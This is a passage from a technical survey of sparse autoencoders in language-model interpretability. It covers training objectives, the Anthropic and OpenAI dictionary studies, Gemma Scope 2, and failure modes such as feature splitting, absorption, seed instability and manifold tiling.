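The L1 penalty leads training to the French direction. On a French text about nothing in particular, with a strength of 2, the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary that copied the neurons would need two active latents to reconstruct this vector, with a total activity of 2.8. The French latent reconstructs it alone, with an activity of 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the French latent. On the French text about food, the two dictionaries tie at 3. If most inputs contain few features, a dictionary of feature directions has a lower average penalty than a dictionary of neurons, even though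 training never uses the words "French" or "food".

The penalty also has an unwanted effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction in the example has a loss of 0.3. Reducing the two activities to 1.95 and 0.95 adds 0.005 of error but saves 0.01 of penalty, so training prefers readings that are slightly too low. Researchers call this shrinkage. To avoid it, Gao and colleagues used a different encoder, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

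$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2.$$

With $k = 2$, the autoencoder reconstructs the example exactly. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the French latent, and the squared error is 1. TopK lets researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. But it gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is, and Gao and colleagues think this is probably not optimal.

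Slower methods, such as sparse optimisation that can read many overlapping features together, might recover more features than a sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decided against them in *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because such methods might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is much like an MLP layer, so it should read features about as well as the network does.

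### A layer with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried the method on a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. In that dictionary, 168 latents did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

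One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. The researchers found only one piece of Arabic text among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, so someone who examined only the neurons would almost certainly have missed this latent. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

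The researchers also checked that the model uses this direction. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum made the model generate matching text. This is stronger evidence than the list of examples, because the autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, not from their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues had chosen this latent because it was easy to test, so they also examined more typical ones. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn judged text from the whole range of activations, because the top-activating examples alone can be misleading. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable and 0 meant that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron represented. Latents also did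 better in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude used a written description of each latent or neuron to judge which output tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, so the text alone does not account for the original dictionary's structure. In the second, they trained another copy of the model from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron and its closest match.

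It is harder to tell how much of the layer the dictionary captures. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as the share of features found, because they expect a long tail of features that each contribute very little. Recovering the last few percent may take more latents than recovering all the rest.

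### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is an easy case because it probably has few features and its latents act almost directly on the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method also works on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

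Many latents respond to concepts far more abstract than a script. One fires on errors in computer code, such as a division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the error. Another latent fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

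For each of four simple latents, a second model rated how well the text at about a thousand activations matched the latent's description. Strong activations nearly always matched, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how often a latent is inactive when its concept is present, so they have good evidence on precision but little on recall.

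They also compared random latents with random neurons. For 82 percent of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Latents were also clearly easier to describe than neurons. So in this much larger model, as in the one-layer model, the dictionary contained much that a search through single neurons would have missed.

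To find the relevant latents among millions, researchers can give the model a related sentence and rank the latents. Ranking them by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the output, works better than ranking them by how strongly they fire. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest measured effect, compared with three of the ten most active. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California ranked 70th and 97th by activation, though both were among the five whose removal most weakened the answer, "Sacramento".

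A ready-made dictionary can make a concept much easier to find for someone who has only one or two examples of it. The researchers also tried finding directions without the dictionary, though for only a few concepts. They took the small sets of example prompts that had led them to a latent and subtracted the average activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most did not steer the model as intended. Each set had very few examples, and probes do much better with thousands of labels.

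### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they trained on activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through each model. They trained the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, which stop firing during training and never recover. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, about 65 percent were dead. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7 percent by starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and by adding a small term to the loss that trains dead latents to predict whatever the other latents fail to reconstruct. As a result, their 16-million-latent dictionary had more working latents than the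 34-million-latent one.

They then measured how the error depends on the number of latents, $n$, and the number active per token, $k$. For GPT-4, autoencoders trained until they stopped improving followed the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k},$$

where $L$ is the share of the variance that the reconstruction misses. The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The table gives the values from the formula for two settings of $k$.

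| Active latents, $k$ | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary reduces the first part of the error by about 11 percent, so halving that part takes a dictionary about 71 times as large. Gao and colleagues had not expected the second part, and suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary of directions can compress.

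An autoencoder can have a low error without helping anyone understand the model. With $k = 1$ and unlimited latents, it could store a copy of every possible activation vector and rebuild each one perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the latents in other ways, mostly on GPT-2 small. For each of 61 labelled tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label, much as Gurnee and colleagues had looked for the best single neuron. Larger dictionaries generally contained better latents for these tasks. Removing a latent also had a narrower effect on the output than removing one coordinate of the residual stream. By one measure, the effect was spread over 10 to 14 percent of the vocabulary for latents, compared with 60 percent for coordinates.

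Latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, so their descriptions need more care. One latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" is too broad for it, but still gets a high score on Bills and colleagues' test, which depends far more on recall than on precision. Gao and colleagues also report that a large share of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. Their GPT-4 examples include latents for one concept across several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings, but these examples don't show what the typical latent is like.

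When GPT-4's residual stream was replaced with the reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder, its loss rose to that of a language model trained with about 10 percent of its compute. This figure is more informative than the more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero and gives the same autoencoder 98.2 percent. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. For the same reason, the 98.2 percent cannot be read as a better result than the 79 percent for the one-layer model, where zeroing the MLP layer did much less harm.

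The 10 percent figure shows that the part of the activations the dictionary misses matters a great deal to GPT-4's predictions. It can't be read as the share of GPT-4's concepts that the dictionary contains, because nobody knows how loss relates to the number of concepts. The autoencoder was still improving when training stopped for lack of compute, so the method could do somewhat better than this. But it trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short for some of GPT-4's more interesting behaviour to appear.

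### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 series, always allowing 32 active latents per token. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the gap in the number of latents needed was wider at lower errors. Even if a dictionary is large enough for a small model, increasing its size in proportion to the number of model parameters may not make it large enough for a large model.

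One likely reason is that larger models represent more features, as the probing results for facts about people suggest. But holding $k$ at 32 could also produce this result. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 latents will capture a smaller share of them however large the dictionary is. Allowing larger models more active latents would help separate the two explanations, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Either way, dictionaries of the same size and sparsity will capture a larger model's features less completely.

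This is almost the reverse of the result for labelled probes, whose errors fell as models grew. A probe has to find only one direction, while a dictionary has to rebuild the whole activation vector, including everything else the larger model has learned to represent. So the same concept can be easier to find with a probe in a larger model, but harder to find in a dictionary of fixed size.

### Which concepts get a latent

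Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with too few latents for all of a model's features leaves out rare concepts first. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary.

To study this more systematically, they chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept. They then counted how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

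A concept's frequency predicted well whether a dictionary had a latent for it, with roughly the same threshold in all four categories. A dictionary was more likely than not to have the latent if the concept occurred more than about once in $A$ tokens, where $A$ is the number of latents that are not dead, though the measured threshold was slightly lower than $1/A$. With frequencies rescaled by $A$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

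Suppose the name of some chemical element occurs once in five million tokens. The table shows roughly what each dictionary should contain.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Working latents, $A$ | Approximate threshold | Latent for the element? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens | Unlikely |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens | Unlikely |
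| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens | Likely |

An element that occurs once in two million tokens should already have a latent in the middle dictionary, and one that occurs once in 50 million tokens will probably have none in any of the three. All three dictionaries were trained on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so whether a given element's latent can be found depends only on the size of the dictionary.

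A model may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it, and the dictionary may still capture that concept by combining other latents. For example, the reconstruction can specify New York City by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State, though a person searching for a New York City latent would find none. The same kind of composition complicates sparse probing, but here it occurs among latents.

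It is also unclear whether a concept's rarity matters in Sonnet's training data or in the autoencoder's, because the two are so similar that a concept rare in one is rare in the other. Sonnet may represent rare elements less distinctly, or the autoencoder may have had too few examples to learn their directions. Training the autoencoder on text about chemistry would be an easy way to fix the second problem, but no choice of text for the autoencoder would help much with the first.

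### The price of a rare concept

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, roughly 83 times as many as in Templeton and colleagues' largest. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn a latent for it, the number of tokens must also increase 83-fold, and the compute about 7,000-fold.

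Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that somewhat less compute is needed. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew only as $n^{0.65}$. At that rate, the total compute would increase about 1,500-fold. Gao and colleagues point out that this growth rate cannot hold indefinitely, because each latent would end up with almost no examples to learn from.

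The dictionary would also need a very large number of weights. With a residual stream as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's, a billion latents would need about eight trillion weights for the encoder and decoder, a thousand times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has, and would cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding all of Sonnet's features this way, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and they conclude that the field needs far more efficient methods.

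The computation needed to train a dictionary matters most in large models. If concepts behave like the rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the concepts that only a large model has are mostly rare, and a dictionary of practical size leaves them out. A small model's dictionary could therefore look more complete because the model has fewer concepts to find. A labelled probe avoids part of this computation, since it needs enough examples of one concept but no latents for the others, though it can't reveal a concept that nobody has labelled.

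### Open dictionaries and what laboratories use now

Few researchers can afford to train such dictionaries, so many rely on published ones. The broadest set for comparing model sizes is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports that the set covers every layer of five models, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and includes versions for the chat models.

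These autoencoders use a third kind of encoder, called JumpReLU. It gives each latent its own threshold, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Like TopK, it avoids shrinkage, but it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. The loss penalizes the number of active latents rather than their total activity, with an extra penalty for latents that fire too often. When the extra penalty was strong enough, no latent fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. In tests on the one-billion-parameter model, latents that fire rarely were somewhat easier to describe than those that fire often, and wider dictionaries reduced the error without making descriptions much worse.

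The dictionaries have the same sizes for all five models. Every layer has one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 256,000, and four selected layers also have one with about a million for the residual stream. This makes it easy to run the same analysis on a small model and on one 100 times its size. But if Gemma behaves like the GPT-4 series, a million latents will leave out more of the 27-billion-parameter model than of the 270-million-parameter one. If a concept has a latent for the small model but not for the large one, the large model may well still represent it, with only the dictionary missing it.

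Gemma Scope 2 also contains transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it describes the layer's computation rather than its activations. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together, which helps when a network spreads one feature over several layers. Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders and has used them to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. McDougall and colleagues confirmed on a Gemma prompt that explaining a prediction takes fewer latents with a cross-layer transcoder than with separate transcoders. But the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

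Laboratories have also become more selective about where to use the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in using existing autoencoders, for example to find out why a model hallucinates or how a jailbreak works, than in designing new ones. They also want to compare the method with simpler baselines on such tasks. Other researchers, including Arora and colleagues, have gone back to neurons, which are already part of the model and need no extra training, an advantage that grows as models get larger.

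## Where sparse autoencoders split, merge or miss features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different features, depending on the dictionary size, the number of latents that can be active at once, and the random initial weights. Training optimizes for accurate, sparse reconstruction, which a dictionary can sometimes achieve better by describing the model's features less faithfully.

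### Splitting

In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary for the same layer, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it changes only the dictionary, unlike neuron splitting, which is a change in the model as it grows.

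*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) detected splitting by training k-sparse probes on latents, instead of neurons, to find those that indicate a word's first letter. For "L", a probe with two latents scored much higher than a probe with one, so the dictionary had split the feature. For "N", a second latent hardly helped. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents.

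A split doesn't prove that the model has the finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data that had no finer features. The data formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so two latents could describe them. But over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences where a name could take one of two positions, and found at least ten latents for the name's position. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

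### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of what a general latent detects, and the general one stops firing in those cases. For example, a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that detects words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead and also carries the information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues set that latent to zero, the model's score for S fell by more than 6 relative to its average score for other letters. Setting any other latent to zero changed this difference by less than 0.5.

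The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions $w_S$ and $w_{\text{short}}$, each of length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. With one latent per feature, the word "short" activates both latents, for a total activity of 2. If the second latent instead points along $w_S + w_{\text{short}}$, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with an activity of only 1.41. The first latent can avoid firing on "short" by reading along $w_S - w_{\text{short}}$, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on that word and still gives 1 on other words that begin with S. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. The example needs only two features in two dimensions, so absorption can occur without superposition.

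Absorption is easy to miss because every word that activates the S latent begins with S, so the latent's precision is fine and only its recall falls. Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 35 percent, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first letters.

In a broader study, which Shi and colleagues review, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries. In every design, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe. It also made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations without the later ones.

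### Hedging

When a dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for every feature, it can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging in later work.

Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have perpendicular directions and equal variance, and a dictionary has only one latent for both. Ignoring the ReLU, a latent that points along "Christmas" captures half of their combined variance. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, a latent halfway between the two directions captures 75 percent. Training therefore favours the halfway latent, so someone looking for "Christmas" in this dictionary would find a latent that also fires on ordinary December texts.

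A merged latent can accurately reflect the network. Toy networks with very little capacity merged correlated features into one direction, so a dictionary that also merged them would be correct. Reconstruction error can't distinguish this case from one where only the dictionary merges the features.

According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that allowing too few active latents also mixes correlated features, and that allowing too many mixes features in other ways. They think many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

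### Do larger dictionaries refine smaller ones?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large dictionary is just a more detailed version of a small one, as it would be if splitting were the only effect of size. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it had duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented.

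Larger dictionaries find features that smaller ones miss. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were this different from every latent in the smallest. One fired on "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Sparse autoencoders also combine features. In Olah's example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary might have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary has room for a "blue square" latent that fires alone. This is sparser, but it no longer shows that the model represents colour and shape separately.

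To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

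These results show that larger dictionaries contain combinations of directions found in smaller ones, but they don't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45 percent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Leask and colleagues also didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately.

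### Dictionaries from different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired up the latents to make the two dictionaries match as closely as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

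Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87 percent accuracy. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on word fragments. A researcher with only the second dictionary might conclude that the model had no feature for these abbreviations.

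In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined how much the disagreement matters. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2. About half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, while 8 to 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable ones.

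The unstable latents changed direction from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries reliably found the plane but divided it differently each time, and a given latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

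Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Standard ReLU autoencoders were much more stable than TopK ones, with less than 1 percent of their latents unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Training TopK autoencoders for longer helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of their latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

### Dictionaries with almost random directions

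In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the usual scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction and trained the rest of the autoencoder normally.

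| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe using one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because these gaps are small, a good score on such tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features. But the restriction still leaves considerable room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to one of the model's features. If all 73,728 directions were random, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09, because the layer has 2,304 dimensions.

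When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The one-latent probe's score barely changed, and at one sparsity setting it was 0.70 with either frozen or normally trained directions. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

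They also tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and BatchTopK, a close variant, recovered 3 of the 3,200. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features behind them, although the features in this test were independent, unlike those in real text.

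Another control trains a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. Heap and colleagues found that its latents can still get plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this on an untrained GPT-2, but found that few of the latents reappeared from one seed to another, a problem that could not be seen from the descriptions.

Tests with known answers also distinguish trained from untrained networks. In a study of chess-playing transformers by Karvonen and colleagues, latents from the best dictionary reconstructed the positions of the pieces with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an untrained transformer and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained one. The dictionaries captured real information about the board, but less than the probes did.

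### Comparison with probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents with ordinary probes in four conditions where a ready-made dictionary might help: few labels, many more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and data unlike the training examples. Shi and colleagues report that logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in all four, though latents did better on some datasets. Adding latent-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones did not reliably improve the combination.

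Wu and colleagues reached a similar result with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Probes and differences between average activations detected the concepts better than latents did. On a steering test scored from 0 to 2, latents averaged 0.165, differences between average activations 0.239, and prompting 0.894. Part of the problem was that the dictionaries contained useful latents that the automatic labels did not identify. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose latents from the same dictionaries, steering improved to nearly the level of a common fine-tuning method, though it remained worse than prompting.

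Users of sparse autoencoders mainly reply that these comparisons leave out the method's chief advantage, its ability to suggest concepts nobody thought to label. This is a good reason to explore with a dictionary and then train a probe on the concepts it turns up, although the dictionary can still miss concepts.

There is also a theoretical case for the method in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines the classical guarantees for sparse optimisation, which require features to be mixed linearly, with a newer result that networks trained on classification do represent the features behind their data as a linear mixture, under certain assumptions. The guarantees don't cover the simpler encoder of a standard autoencoder, so its errors don't refute this argument.

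*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover what two networks have in common. Two networks may represent the same features along different directions, which makes their raw activations look unrelated. If each stores the same 1,000 features along its own random directions in 100 dimensions, a standard similarity measure gives only about 0.09 out of 1. In simulations, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the two networks recovered much of the hidden similarity. In pairs of vision models, including DINO and CLIP, one model's latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

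The evidence from real models is weaker than that from simulations. For each pair of vision models, the researchers trained the two autoencoders jointly, so that either model's latents could reconstruct both models' activations. Training therefore favoured shared latents. The latents also provided twice as many predictors as the raw activations.

In these simulations, however, two wide networks that share only some features can have more similar raw activations than two narrow networks that share all of them, because the wide networks compress their features less. Larger models may therefore have more similar raw activations even if they have no more features in common.

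### Circles and other curved features

Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that each have a single direction, but some features need several. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, which take two dimensions to represent. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small had equally clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a clean circle doesn't show that the model can use it.

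A dictionary can approximate a circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that ReLU autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss this way until they had used dozens of latents. If adding latents to cover a common manifold (a curve such as a circle, a surface or a higher-dimensional shape) lowers the loss more than using them to find rare features, training will favour covering the manifold.

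To estimate how far this could go, they supposed that feature $i$, in order of frequency, occurs with probability $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its error to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The best dictionary of $N$ latents minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

When the loss is at its minimum, giving one more latent to any covered feature (one with at least one latent) would reduce the loss by the same amount, so $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most of the latents go to the most common features, and the number of covered features grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as large covers only about 160 times as many features.

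Even one such manifold could take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only three million features. The other 97 million or so latents were used to represent the manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know whether this happens in real models. When the points on their artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping the autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues found at least a milder form of tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. For a manifold that represents years, most of their dictionaries learned separate latents for decades and for final digits. Across the manifolds they studied, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions needed.

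### What reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary misses part of the activations. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. This gives 31 percent for 16,384 latents, 22 percent for about a million, and 19 percent however large the dictionary becomes. The last figure is an extrapolation, and other methods might do better.

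In tests on several dictionaries, a linear map from the original activations explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the size of the reconstruction error. Small and large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues suggest that the error combines features the dictionary hasn't learned, dense structure that a few latents can't capture, and mistakes introduced by the autoencoder.

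What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter to the model's behaviour, as it did in GPT-4. Marks and colleagues used latents to trace how a language model performs tasks, and kept the reconstruction errors as separate components. When they removed the errors from the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. A list of active latents may therefore look like a full explanation even though it leaves out some of the computation.

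### Counting latents in a small and a large model

A researcher might find one latent for French in a small model and five in a large one. The large model may distinguish kinds of French text that the small one does not, but a larger or sparser dictionary could produce the same result. The number of latents also doesn't measure importance. Braun and colleagues found a dictionary with 593 latents for a single direction in GPT-2 small, even though that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. The direction accounted for a lot of variance, but a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents for it.

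Using dictionaries of the same size for both models doesn't solve the problem, because the larger model's dictionary will miss more features and may also merge more of them. Enlarging that dictionary reduces these errors but makes splitting and absorption more likely.

Dictionary size may even reverse a comparison between models. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from two different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents in Pythia 160M but only 30 percent in Llama 3 8B. The Llama dictionaries had four times as many latents, though, and within Pythia, larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion, so the gap may not mean that larger models have less reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 latents for every model and found the opposite pattern. Depending on the layer, 56 to 68 percent of latents were stable in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 34 to 48 percent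 in the much smaller GPT-2. The larger model's latents may be more stable because a small dictionary for a large model contains mostly common features, which different seeds are more likely to find.

A fairer comparison would train dictionaries of several sizes and seeds on each model, and count only latents that keep reappearing. It would also use a probe trained on labelled data to check whether a concept with no latent is missing from the model. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments come closest to the dictionary comparison, but their three models come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

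## Carrying features from a small model to a larger one

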